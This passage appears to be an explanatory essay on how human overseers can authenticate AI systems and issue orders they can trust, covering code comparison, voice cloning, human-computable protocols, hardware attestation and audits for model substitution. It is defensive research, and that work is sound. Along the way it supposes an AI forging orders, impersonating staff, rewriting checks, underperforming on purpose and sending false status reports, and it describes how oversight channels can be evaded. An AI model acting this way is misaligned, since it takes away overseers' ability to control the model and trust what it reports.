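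Those two figures are probably too low, because the calculation includes keys that change a few bits in each of the middle words, and the user would notice the change in any word she checked. Counting whole words instead gives about 2⁶² and 2⁴⁶ tries. A well-funded attacker could still manage 2⁴⁶. With an SAS, the attacker could not search at all, and an overseer who checked only three of the six digits would have a 99.9% chance of seeing a difference.

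### The voice on the telephone

An overseer can compare every digit correctly and still accept an attacker's key if the attacker supplies one of the two codes. A man-in-the-middle attacker took part in the key exchange with the overseer's laptop, so she knows what code it displays. If she can also answer the phone posing as the technician in the data centre, she can read that code out. The codes will match, so careful comparison and extra digits won't expose her, and she will succeed if her voice convinces the overseer.

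Numeric codes are especially easy to forge, because an attacker can assemble any of them from recordings of the ten spoken digits. Shirvanian and colleagues describe an attacker who splices such recordings into a live call. Even with some digits missing, she can produce a code that nearly matches the expected one. If the listener expects 1234 and the real speaker says 4567, recordings of 1, 3 and 4 let her change it to 1534, where only the second digit is wrong.

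In 2014 Shirvanian and Saxena tested whether people comparing word codes could detect imitated voices. Listeners could not tell the fake voice from the real one in about half the cases, according to Vazquez Sandoval and colleagues. In 2015 Shirvanian and Saxena tested codes of two to four words in calls, and people accepted about 30% of the attacked sessions. Some of those attacks tampered with the voice and others only with the keys.

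Voice-cloning software now needs only a short sample of someone's speech. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the person it imitated about 80% of the time, and correctly identified voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In a 2025 experiment by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real ones to be human.

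It would be unwise to count on an overseer noticing a fake voice on a call, even one imitating a colleague she talks to every week. She might do better with a familiar voice than these listeners did with strangers, but they knew that some voices were fake and only had to judge them, while she would be concentrating on digits.

If a voice no longer identifies the speaker, a spoken code is only as trustworthy as the route of the call. If the overseer dials a number she already had for the data centre, an attacker must redirect the call or take over the line. That is harder than imitating the technician, as long as the call does not cross a network the attacker controls. An incoming call offers much less protection because callers can fake the displayed number. An AI system that can place calls could imitate the technician and confirm its own code, leaving the overseer without an independent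 check.

Vazquez Sandoval and colleagues warn that an impostor who does not know the code can ask the overseer to read hers out and then reply that it matches. The overseer should therefore hear the code from the other end before revealing her own. When both ends need to check, the technician could read the first three digits and the overseer the last three, but each would then be checking only three digits.

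Overseers can avoid the problem by visiting the data centre or having a technician bring the code in person. Asking a personal question during the call is easier but isn't enough on its own, because an attacker between the two callers can put the same question to the real technician and relay the answer. To prevent this, the answer has to be part of the key exchange.

### Making carelessness harmless

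A person who has to type the code cannot skip it. In the 2009 experiment by Kainda and colleagues, copying a number from one phone to the other took 17 seconds instead of six, and 13% of attempts failed. Those failures delayed people but did not let an attacker in, and the researchers considered typing the best compromise. The extra 11 seconds would matter little to an overseer who connects to a new AI system once a month.

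Typing the code does not protect against a forged voice, though, and it can create a new problem if the software treats the code as a secret, as in the method confusion attack on Bluetooth described in the previous section. The miss rate m does not affect that attack, because the user copies the digits correctly and never sees two different codes.

Software can avoid the mistake by comparing the typed digits only with the code it has computed itself. Knowing the digits then doesn't help an attacker, because they don't work as a password. The endpoint also has to refuse any other pairing method that would accept them as one.

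In *Secure and Usable Out-Of-Band Channels for Ad Hoc Mobile Device Interactions* (2010), Kainda, Flechais and Roscoe tested two designs intended to force people to pay attention with less typing. The 28 participants took about 13 seconds with either design.

In the first design, one device shows a numbered list of three words, two of which represent the code. The other device shows one word at a time, and the user types its number. A user who guesses instead of looking has at least a one-in-six chance of getting both right, compared with one in a million for guessing a six-digit code.

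The second design shows the user two numbers, one after the other, to compare with the number on the other device. One is the real code and the other is random, and the user doesn't know which is which. The device connects only if she answers "match" for the real code and "different" for the random one, so pressing "match" twice without thinking fails. But a user who sees that the first number differs may assume that the second must match and confirm it without looking. During an attack neither number matches, and half the time the second is the attacker's code, so confirming it connects her to the attacker. Kainda and colleagues call both designs resistant to security failures, but they based this on reasoning about the designs and did not test it with simulated attacks.

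Software can also do the whole comparison. In a 2017 experiment by Shirvanian and colleagues, students in the same room scanned a QR code, a square barcode that holds the full key, and the app checked it. The only error came from a student who reported a match after the app had found a mismatch, so the software should refuse the connection itself instead of asking the user whether the codes match. For remote users, Signal added a feature that compares its code with one the user has copied from another message. *Automating Key Fingerprint Comparisons in Secure Mobile Messaging Apps* (Alatawi and Saxena, 2025) also uses Signal as its case for automating the check. Automation prevents errors caused by tired eyes, but if the code arrived by email, an attacker who can forge the email can still supply a matching code.

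Vazquez Sandoval and colleagues propose replacing the code comparison with a password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE). The two people type words they both remember, or one asks a question and both type the answer. The software uses the resulting key to authenticate their public keys. Nobody has to compare codes or recognise a voice, and a careless user fails to connect.

The risk now is that an attacker guesses the words. If a question such as "Where did we first meet?" has 50 plausible answers, one guess succeeds with probability 2%, about the same as the risk from an overseer who misses one mismatch in fifty. But a failed guess can look like a network fault, whereas a failed attack on an SAS leaves two different codes on display. Two random words from a list of 2,048 give about four million possibilities and are not much harder to remember than the answer to a question. Typing errors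 also count against the limit on guesses. If 13% of attempts contain an error, as with the typed numbers in the 2009 experiment, about one overseer in 450 would fail three times in a row and be locked out.

Two colleagues can rely on memories they share, but an AI system's endpoint holds only what someone has stored on it, so the operator would have to enter the words in advance.

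## When the person has no device to trust

Both kinds of protocol described so far depend on the overseer's laptop to run the password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) or compute the short authentication string (SAS) correctly, and to show her the true result. But she can't always trust the laptop. Malware can take it over, and an overseer who is travelling may have to borrow one. An organisation might even let the AI system administer the computers from which people supervise it.

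An overseer reveals a reusable password the first time she types it on a corrupted terminal. A PAKE hides the password from the network, but a keylogger on the terminal records it before the protocol starts. Whoever controls the terminal can then pose as her from any other computer until she changes the password.

A short authentication string (SAS) contains no secret to steal, but on a terminal the overseer can't trust, a matching code doesn't show that her commands reach the AI system unchanged. The terminal can run the key exchange correctly with the AI system's endpoint. A technician in the data centre then reads out 482913, and the overseer's screen shows the same code because the terminal and the endpoint share a key. When she types "stop job 7", the terminal can send "continue job 7" and display "job 7 stopped".

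### Answers a person can work out unaided

One option is for the overseer to do part of the cryptography mentally, using a human-computable protocol, which a person can carry out from memory without a device. Hopper and Blum's *Secure Human Identification Protocols* (2001) defines a protocol as (α, β, t)-human executable if at least a fraction 1 − α of people can do the computation within t seconds with an error probability below β. They suggested (0.1, 0.1, 10) as an ultimate goal, meaning that nine people in ten would succeed within ten seconds at least nine times in ten. They estimated their own protocols at about (0.9, 0.2, 300), meaning that one person in ten would succeed within five minutes about eight times in ten.

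Their simpler protocol lets a person prove her identity repeatedly with the same secret, even if somebody watches:

1. The overseer and the computer that checks her identity share a secret string of n bits, of which k are ones. She memorises the positions of the ones.
2. The computer sends her a random string of n bits as a challenge.
3. She looks only at her secret positions and works out the parity of the bits there, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd.
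4. She normally answers with the parity, but with probability η she deliberately gives the opposite answer.
5. After m rounds, the computer accepts her if at least (1 − η)m answers were correct.

Suppose the secret is 01001010, so she remembers positions 2, 5 and 7. There are seven rounds, and η is one in seven.

| Challenge | Bits at 2, 5 and 7 | Parity | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11010010 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
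| 00111001 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11101010 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01011100 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 (deliberately wrong) |
| 10000111 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00100101 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01100001 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the seven answers are correct, so the computer accepts her. Someone guessing every answer would get at least six right one time in 16. With 42 rounds and up to six wrong answers allowed, a guesser's chance falls to about 1.4 in a million.

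### Why some answers have to be wrong

If the overseer always answered correctly, an observer could soon work out the secret. The answers to two challenges that differ only in position 2 would differ only if position 2 is part of the secret. Random challenges rarely differ in only one position, but the observer can add several together to get the same effect. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, and it needs only about as many answers as the secret has bits.

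Wrong answers spoil the method because errors accumulate when the observer adds answers together. If each answer is wrong with probability η, the sum of s answers is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

With η at one in seven, a sum of ten answers is right 51.7% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Recovering the secret from such answers is called the learning parity with noise problem. Nobody has proved that random instances of it are hard, but the best general algorithm Hopper and Blum knew needs a number of answers that grows almost exponentially with n. *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026) reports that the best classical attacks are still exponential at the sizes that matter, and that several post-quantum encryption schemes depend on the problem's difficulty.

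The errors also have to be unpredictable. But if the overseer decides at random in each round whether to answer wrongly, she will give two or more wrong answers in 26% of seven-round logins, and the computer will refuse her. She might avoid this by planning exactly one wrong answer per login. An observer who knew this habit, however, could add up all seven answers and flip the result to get one error-free equation per login. About 200 logins would reveal a 200-bit secret. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) analyses attacks on more general patterns of error. For a pattern of fixed complexity, the attacks' running time grows only as a power of the secret's length.

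### What it costs and how it fails

Hopper and Blum tested the protocol on a Coke machine in their department, which gave a free drink to anyone who could log in. The secret was a set of 15 positions out of 200, and a login took seven rounds. In one week, 54 people made 195 attempts and succeeded in 155. Successful logins took 166 seconds on average. At that pace, the 42 rounds needed to keep out guessers would take nearly 17 minutes. Logins would be shorter with decimal digits. If the overseer adds the digits at her secret positions and answers with the last digit of the sum, a guesser passes seven rounds about six times in a million.

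A short list of secret positions is easier to remember but also easier to attack, because an attacker can try half of the positions at a time and look for two halves that fit together. Finding the Coke machine's secret this way takes about 2⁴⁶ steps, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Hopper and Blum's example of a strong secret, with 19 positions out of 1,000, takes about 2⁷⁸. *A New Human Identification Protocol and Coppersmith's Baby-Step Giant-Step Algorithm* (Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang, 2010) later described a generic attack that further lowers the security of some of the best schemes for unaided people.

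A corrupted terminal can break the protocol more easily because it controls what the overseer sees. It can show her the same challenge several times and take her most common answer as correct. This removes the errors, so Gaussian elimination works again. The protocol therefore resists someone who only watches, but fails against a terminal that interferes. Hopper and Blum outlined a second protocol in which the person can detect altered challenges. To keep a guesser's chance of success at one in a million, the overseer would have to do at least 576 additions in her head, and they thought this protocol was unlikely to be practical.

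Easier schemes have leaked their secrets faster. In *On Limitations of Designing Leakage-Resilient Password Systems*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2012) simulated attacks on several schemes that ask people to recognise secret pictures or symbols. They recovered the secret of one, Convex Hull Click, after two recorded logins on average. Another, Undercover, took six logins, although it hid the meaning of the user's answers from the observer. They concluded that a secure scheme always demands considerable mental work, and that a usable one needs a trusted device.

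### Human authenticated key exchange

Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange*, set a more modest goal. They accept that an overseer who logs in from a corrupted terminal loses that session, but try to protect every session she runs on an uncorrupted terminal. They call a protocol that does this human authenticated key exchange (HAKE).

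The overseer's part comes from Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*. She memorises a secret digit for each of, say, 100 pictures. A challenge shows 14 of them, numbered 0 to 13, and she works out one digit:

1. She adds the digits for pictures 10 and 11 and keeps the last digit of the sum. If they are 7 and 5, she gets 2.
2. She finds picture 2 and recalls its digit, say 8.
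3. She adds the digits for pictures 12 and 13, say 6 and 3. The total is 17, so her answer is 7.

After some practice, the lead author needed 7.5 seconds for a calculation of this length. He memorised the digits for 100 pictures in about two hours.

HAKE wraps these answers in a key exchange between the terminal and the AI system's endpoint:

1. The terminal picks a random number and sends the endpoint a commitment to it.
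2. The endpoint replies with a random number of its own. The two numbers together determine the challenge.
3. The terminal shows the challenge, and the overseer types her answer.
4. The terminal opens its commitment, so the endpoint can compute the challenge and the answer too.
5. Both run a PAKE with the answer as a one-time password, which gives them a session key.

The commitment stops an attacker who has recorded one challenge and its answer from posing as the endpoint and replaying the challenge. Because the PAKE hides the answers from attackers on the network, the secret digits leak only through logins on corrupted terminals. With five-digit answers and a slightly different formula, Boldyreva and colleagues estimate that the secret could remain secure through about 2,000 such logins.

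That estimate covers random challenges, but a corrupted terminal can also choose which challenges to show the overseer. In a longer version of the protocol, she therefore sends the endpoint a random challenge after the key exchange and checks the reply. If the reply is wrong, she should suspect the terminal and consider replacing her secret. Two five-digit calculations take about 75 seconds at the lead author's speed, and she also has to pick 70 pictures at random for her challenge. The protocol's security depends on a conjecture about how hard the digits are to recover, and Boldyreva and colleagues left part of the analysis of chosen challenges to future work.

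Suppose the overseer uses her own laptop on Monday and Wednesday, and a borrowed one with malware on Tuesday:

| | Terminal | Reusable password with a PAKE | HAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Honest | Protected | Protected |
| Tuesday | Corrupted | Exposed | Exposed |
| Wednesday | Honest | The attacker can pose as either side | Protected |

HAKE does not protect Tuesday's session. The malware can relay every challenge and answer unchanged, so that the overseer's check succeeds, and then use the session key to read reports and change orders. HAKE also fails if the secret leaks from the other end. The endpoint stores the same picture digits the overseer has memorised, so an AI system that could read them could answer any challenge in her name. Boldyreva and colleagues left open the problem of designing a version in which the endpoint stores only a verifier, as in an augmented PAKE.

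*Involving Humans in the Cryptographic Loop* (Hekkala, Nikula and colleagues, 2021) describes a working prototype in which users spot changed words in a familiar story and add up secret numbers for the words' colours. With only six colours, this is much easier than memorising 100 pictures, but the researchers rated its security as poor. The prototype also needs a trusted phone.

### Printed codes and small devices

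A printed list of random codes can give later sessions the same protection without mental arithmetic. The operator prints the list, and the overseer crosses off one code at each login. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* asks for at least six digits per code, secure delivery of the list, and a check that accepts each code only once, so a code recorded at one login will not work at the next. But a corrupted terminal can display a false message that a code was mistyped, prompt for the next one, and store the unused code. NIST does not count such lists as resistant to phishing, in which a false login page collects what people type.

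A login code says nothing about what the overseer orders afterwards. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, describe a better use of paper, taken from internet voting, in which each candidate has a separate code. For an overseer, the sheet could list orders:

| Order | Code to type | Reply on receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 402 913 | 118 460 |
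| Resume | 771 045 | 650 932 |
| Shut down | 038 266 | 927 501 |

If she types 038 266, the terminal cannot change the order to "resume", because it does not have that code. It cannot fake the reply either. If the sheet is fresh, the code does not reveal which order she gave. The terminal can still block the code or deliver it next week, so the codes should expire. The sheet also limits her to the orders printed on it, and she needs new codes each time.

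A small separate device removes the need for new sheets. The simplest kind shows a new passcode every 30 or 60 seconds. Such a device can replace the mental arithmetic in HAKE. Boldyreva and colleagues give a version that finishes only after the passcode has expired, so revealing it does no harm. However, as with a printed login code, the terminal can log in with the passcode and then send a different order.

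Basin and colleagues describe a device that protects the order itself. The overseer types "stop job 7" into the terminal, which passes it to the device. The device displays the order with a message authentication code, computed with a key that only the device and the far end hold. She checks the words and types the code into the terminal. She will see the wrong words if the terminal gave the device a different order. If the terminal changes the order afterwards, the code will not match when the far end checks it. This does not settle what the device must display for more complicated actions.

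| On a corrupted terminal | Later logins stay safe | Nobody can change the order | The order stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable password | No | No | No |
| HAKE from memory | Yes | No | No |
| Printed login codes | Yes, except codes the terminal has kept | No | No |
| Printed code for each order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passcode device | Yes | No | No |
| Device that displays the order | Yes | Yes | No |

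To keep an arbitrary order secret as well, the overseer would have to type it into the trusted device instead of the terminal.

### A part that the AI system does not control

Basin and colleagues proved that if the computer is dishonest and the person shares no secret with the far end, no protocol can give her a secure channel without a trusted device or sheet. They assumed that people can copy, compare and choose random values but cannot do cryptography unaided, so the proof does not settle whether an overseer could compute an authentication code for each order in her head. In HAKE, the person's answers authenticate only the login, not each order.

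Every protocol for overseeing an AI system needs at least one component that the system does not control. If the system controls every computer the overseer uses, HAKE protects none of her sessions. A phone adds no protection if the system manages it too. A printed sheet of codes helps only if the system could not read the codes when they were generated and printed.

Basin and colleagues assume that the far end of the channel is honest, but an AI system that can read the stored codes can forge orders, and one that can rewrite the checking program can ignore real ones. An organisation could keep the codes and the checking program on a small separate computer that can cut the AI system's power or network access. The overseer could then type "038 266" on a terminal that the AI system runs. The system could block the code, but she would then get no reply and know to use another route.

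## What a verified key shows about an AI system

Suppose the pairing has worked. The overseer's laptop is free of malware, it holds the public key of the AI system's endpoint, and no attacker sits between them. The overseer would now like to conclude that she is dealing with the system her organisation tested, and that it will behave as it did in the tests. The key alone does not show this. She needs four further claims, and each rests on the one before:

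| Claim | Possible evidence | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| This runtime holds the key | Attestation by the hardware | Someone steals the hardware's own signing key |
| The runtime loaded these weights | A hash of the weights, or tests of the output | The operator runs a cheaper model |
| Evaluators tested these weights | Signatures and published hashes | Somebody compressed the model after the tests |
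| The model will behave as it did then | The test results | The prompt, the tools or the tasks are different |

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They determine how it responds to any given text.

### From the key to the runtime

A processor with confidential-computing features can encrypt the memory of running software with keys that the machine's operating system never has. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how a verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with a reference value, the hash of the approved software.

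Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), these chips can produce attestation reports too, and the hardware encrypts the connections between them and the main processor. Prompts, weights and generated text then stay hidden from the host. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the main processor's report, so one signature covers both.

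The software can add data of its own to a report, which lets the overseer's laptop connect the report to the key:

1. The laptop sends a fresh random number.
2. The endpoint hashes this number together with its public key and puts the result in the report.
3. The processor signs the report.
4. The laptop checks the signature, the hash of the software, and the hash from step 2.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. Including the public key stops an attacker in the middle from forwarding a genuine report while presenting her own key. The approved software must also create the private key itself and be unable to export it. Otherwise the operator could keep a second copy outside the protected memory.

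The report does not show whose machine produced it. An attacker can rent the same kind of processor, load the same approved software, and get a valid report for their own endpoint. The short code from the pairing shows which endpoint the overseer has reached, and the report shows what software runs there, so the overseer needs both checks on the same key.

The operator usually has physical access to the machine, which makes some attacks easier. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists two recent ones, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between the processor and its memory. An overseer who distrusts the operator therefore has reason to want the machines kept in someone else's building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker could use software alone to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors and then forge reports.

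### From the runtime to the weights

The hash taken at startup may not cover the weights, because the software often loads them later from a disk. Imamura describes two ways to cover files loaded after startup. The system can log a hash of every file it opens, in a record that it can add to but not rewrite. Or the processor can record the hash of a policy at startup, and the software then loads only what the policy permits. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft publishes such a policy for one of its services, listing the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation).

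Without attestation, a customer can only check which model is running by studying its answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with some other model is evidence of a swap but not proof. Endpoints from more established companies can also differ from the original model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers inconsistent with the published weights.

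A test can report a different model for an innocent reason, such as a changed system prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept five models unchanged and gave each three different system prompts. One older test wrongly reported a different model in ten of the 15 trials, and another did so in eight. Their own test made this mistake once. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and compares how often the model picks each one. It also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

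A provider can weaken this test by sending some requests to the real model. GPT-5.4-mini passed as GPT-5.4 once the real model handled 40% of requests. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for such mixtures by running the claimed model themselves and measuring how improbable each response is under that model. They adjust for the provider's settings, which shift all responses together, and then count the responses that are still more than three standard deviations more improbable than expected. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, API-TAIL flagged honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the responses, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

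The test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. On long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from that release. This matters for oversight because an older release may lack a safety fix that the new one has.

These tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. An auditor who has the weights and knows the provider's random seed can also rerun the computation, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) do in *DiFR*. A provider who expects a test can prepare for it. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained weaker models to imitate stronger ones well enough to pass several identity checks. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that no software-only audit was reliable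 against a determined provider, and judged trusted hardware the strongest option.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes a mathematical proof that needs no trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. After each response, its software proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation fit the commitment, without revealing the weights. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss the wrong parts with probability

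(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at one half and 105 samples, a single attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider who tries 2⁶⁴ times succeeds with probability about 2⁻⁴¹.

Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the words of every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 691 samples and about 6.6 times the work. Generating a proof is also slow. At a less strict setting, it took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with 0.6 billion weights, though checking a proof of that size takes about ten milliseconds. The largest commercial models are far bigger.

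### A signature in the output probabilities

A language model's output may already carry a signature that nobody added. At each step, the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that these probabilities follow a pattern specific to the model. Near the end of its computation, the model rescales a vector, or list of numbers, to length 1, which places it on a sphere. The last layer then stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and the logarithms of the probabilities reveal where on the ellipse each output lies.

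The check is easy to do by hand when the output has only two numbers. Suppose model A's last layer triples the first number and leaves the second alone. The vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (1.8, 0.8). To check this output, a verifier divides the first number by 3 and finds that the squares of the two numbers add up to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If model B's last layer doubles the first number instead, the verifier divides by 2 and gets 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45, so B did not produce the output.

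A forger who lacks the weights must work out the ellipse from outputs. She needs about d(d + 3)/2 outputs for a model with d dimensions, which is 5 in the example and 33.6 million for a model with 8,192 dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting that many would cost over $16 million. The time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of d, so fitting takes 64 times as long when the dimensions double. By their rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipse for a model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years.

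One proposal is to use the ellipse like the secret key of a message authentication code (MAC). A developer would give it to a trusted third party, who could later settle whether the model had produced a disputed output. As with any MAC, anyone who can check an output can also forge one.

Finlayson and colleagues list several limits of the signature. The difficulty of forging it grows only polynomially with the model's size, which is far weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. Checking it requires log-probabilities, and when they wrote, OpenAI was the only major provider that gave any access to them. Changes to the outputs or the relevant weights erase the signature. An attacker could also save genuine outputs and splice them into a new sequence.

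An overseer also can't rely on the signature to reveal changes in the model's behaviour. The ellipse depends only on the last layers, so an operator could retrain everything before them and keep the same signature.

### From the weights to the tested model

Developers can sign model weights as they sign other software. Google and its partners have released a library for this, which lets users verify that they have exactly the files the developer signed. If someone tampered with the training infrastructure or otherwise altered the model before the developer signed it, the signature will still verify.

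Many people also run a version of the developer's signed file that somebody has compressed to save memory. The compressed file stores each weight as a small code, to be multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.37 becomes code 7, which stands for 0.35. The compressed file has a different hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get an identical file. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but all 198 lacked details of how the compression program had been built.

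Those details matter because some builds round after multiplying and again after adding, while others round once at the end. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits will calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 as 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61, but as 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. Such differences can change the scales the program chooses, and therefore the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, they rebuilt seven of eight test files exactly on ordinary x86 processors. One compiler setting removed the rounding differences between the platforms they tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

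Signing the compressed file shows who published it, but a dishonest publisher can also validly sign a doctored file. Liu and Tsai made changes to one model that were too small for their statistical comparison to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Other researchers have built models that misbehave only after compression. Repeating the compression does not expose this attack, because the compression was done honestly.

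An organisation can avoid part of the problem by testing the compressed file it will run and recording that file's hash. If the developer won't share the file, the overseer can learn only that something with a certain hash is running. Imamura proposes running the tests in confidential-computing hardware as well, so that a signed report links the hash to the results. The prototype examined a Python program, but the design also accepts weights. A developer could still run many tests and publish only the favourable results, so the overseer's organisation should say in advance which tests it requires.

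### From the tested model to its behaviour

No signature or proof shows how an AI system will behave. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

Tests give some statistical evidence. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can have 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. A million requests could still produce up to about 3,000 failures at that rate. The calculation also assumes that the requests resemble the tests, and a model might behave differently if it detects a test.

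A changed prompt alone can make the evidence misleading. Mei and colleagues audited a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged the provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although the provider advertised the right model. The overseer should therefore ask for the hash of the system prompt and a list of the tools, as well as the hash of the weights. Even then, a document that the model reads while working can change what it does next.

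### What copying does to identity

Weights, conversation histories and most private keys are files, and anyone who can read them can copy them. If the operator copies the whole deployment to a second machine at noon, both copies hold the same key and the same history of the system the overseer paired with, including that morning's conversation. She therefore cannot tell them apart by asking about past events. If she orders the system to stop job 7, one copy receives the order and the other may continue the job.

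A key therefore identifies a deployment, meaning the programs and machines that somebody has given the key to. In *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a security design for AI agents, the user generates each agent's keys and signs a record that ties the agent to the user and a device. That record might identify "Alice's calendar agent on this laptop", which would still be accurate if Alice changed the model.

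Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can limit a model to a single instance without tying it to hardware. A private key that cannot leave a chip identifies one machine, but that machine may run many copies of the model that all use the same key.

A secret that changes with every connection, like the one in the telephone protocol ZRTP, can reveal some copying. Suppose two copies start with the same stored secret. The first to connect agrees on a new secret with the overseer's laptop, and the second then presents the old one. The mismatch shows that somebody has either copied the endpoint or restored it from a backup. This method can't detect a copy that never contacts the overseer, so to stop every copy, the overseer needs control over the machines that could run them.

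### Where to keep a short secret

For a password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE), the operator could put the AI system's copy of the password in the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. Unless confidential-computing hardware prevents this, the operator can read the password there, and software that records prompts will probably store it.

People who talk to the model may also be able to extract the password without making the model recite it. Twenty truthful answers to questions such as "Is the code above 500,000?" are enough to identify a six-digit code. The endpoint's limit on guesses does not prevent this, because none of these questions is a login attempt.

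Output probabilities can leak the context too. Finlayson and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that trained programs to reconstruct the preceding text from log-probabilities. A provider that publishes log-probabilities so that customers can check the ellipse may therefore expose a password in the prompt.

Showing the model the password has little benefit. A PAKE requires fresh random values and exact arithmetic with very large numbers, so the model would normally pass the password to a program in the runtime. If the model compared passwords in the chat instead, the overseer would have to send hers before verifying who was receiving it.

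| | In the model's context | In the runtime only |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can read it | Yes, without confidential hardware | Yes, without confidential hardware |
| A conversation can draw it out | Yes | Only if the model's tools can read it |
| It may end up in logs | Yes, with the prompts | Only through a programming mistake |
| Software can count every attempt to learn it | No | Yes, if it is used only for logins |
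| Copying the deployment copies it | Yes | Yes, unless a chip prevents it |

Neither a secret in the runtime nor a password in the context shows which model is running. Any model could repeat the password after reading the same prompt. Developers can train a secret response into the weights, as some methods of marking models do. But once an overseer has asked for the response over an operator's server, the operator can record it and have another model give it next time.

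The runtime is the better place to keep the secret key, provided that the model cannot reach the key through its tools. An agent that can run commands on a server may be able to open the file that holds its keys. A separate program or chip can use the key without revealing it, but the model might still use that program or chip to sign a message that should not be sent.

### Authentic falsehoods

Even if every check succeeds, the overseer may receive the message "job 7 stopped" while job 7 is still running, because authentication doesn't prevent a dishonest system from sending false messages. Stronger authentication may even make the overseer less suspicious of them.

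Song states that the proof of inference does not cover whether outside tools' reports are true. The proof also does not detect a model that deliberately shortens its reasoning, because the model did perform the shortened computation.

The runtime can help the overseer detect some false statements by signing its own log of tool calls. The log would show whether the model sent a stop command for job 7 and what the job scheduler replied, and the overseer could compare this with the model's message. She still has to trust the scheduler, and there may be no tool call to compare with a statement such as "I did my best on the safety test."

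## How an AI system can recognise its overseers

The checks described so far help an overseer identify what she has connected to. The AI system also needs to identify her, because it should take orders from its overseers and not from an impostor. The endpoint can verify her signature as any program would. But the model that has to act on the order receives only the text that the runtime passes on, and "This is your developer, stop job 7" reads the same whoever wrote it.

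The runtime can label text to show where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, divides a conversation into messages, each with a role such as "developer", "user" or "tool". The application sets the role and the model cannot change it, so a role is only as reliable as the software that assigns it. If a thief logs in with the overseer's password, their messages get the overseer's role. Roles also don't identify individuals. When Alice and Bob write in the same group chat, both may have the role "user", and the model can tell them apart only by the names in the text.

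### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI ranks instructions, and a lower rank cannot override a higher one:

| Rank | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec's fixed rules, which no message can change |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | The company that built the application |
| User | The person using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that context can override |
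| None | Web pages, tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

Under this scheme, a user who claims to work for OpenAI still has only a user's authority. Even in a genuine system message, a claim of "safety testing mode" cannot suspend the root rules.

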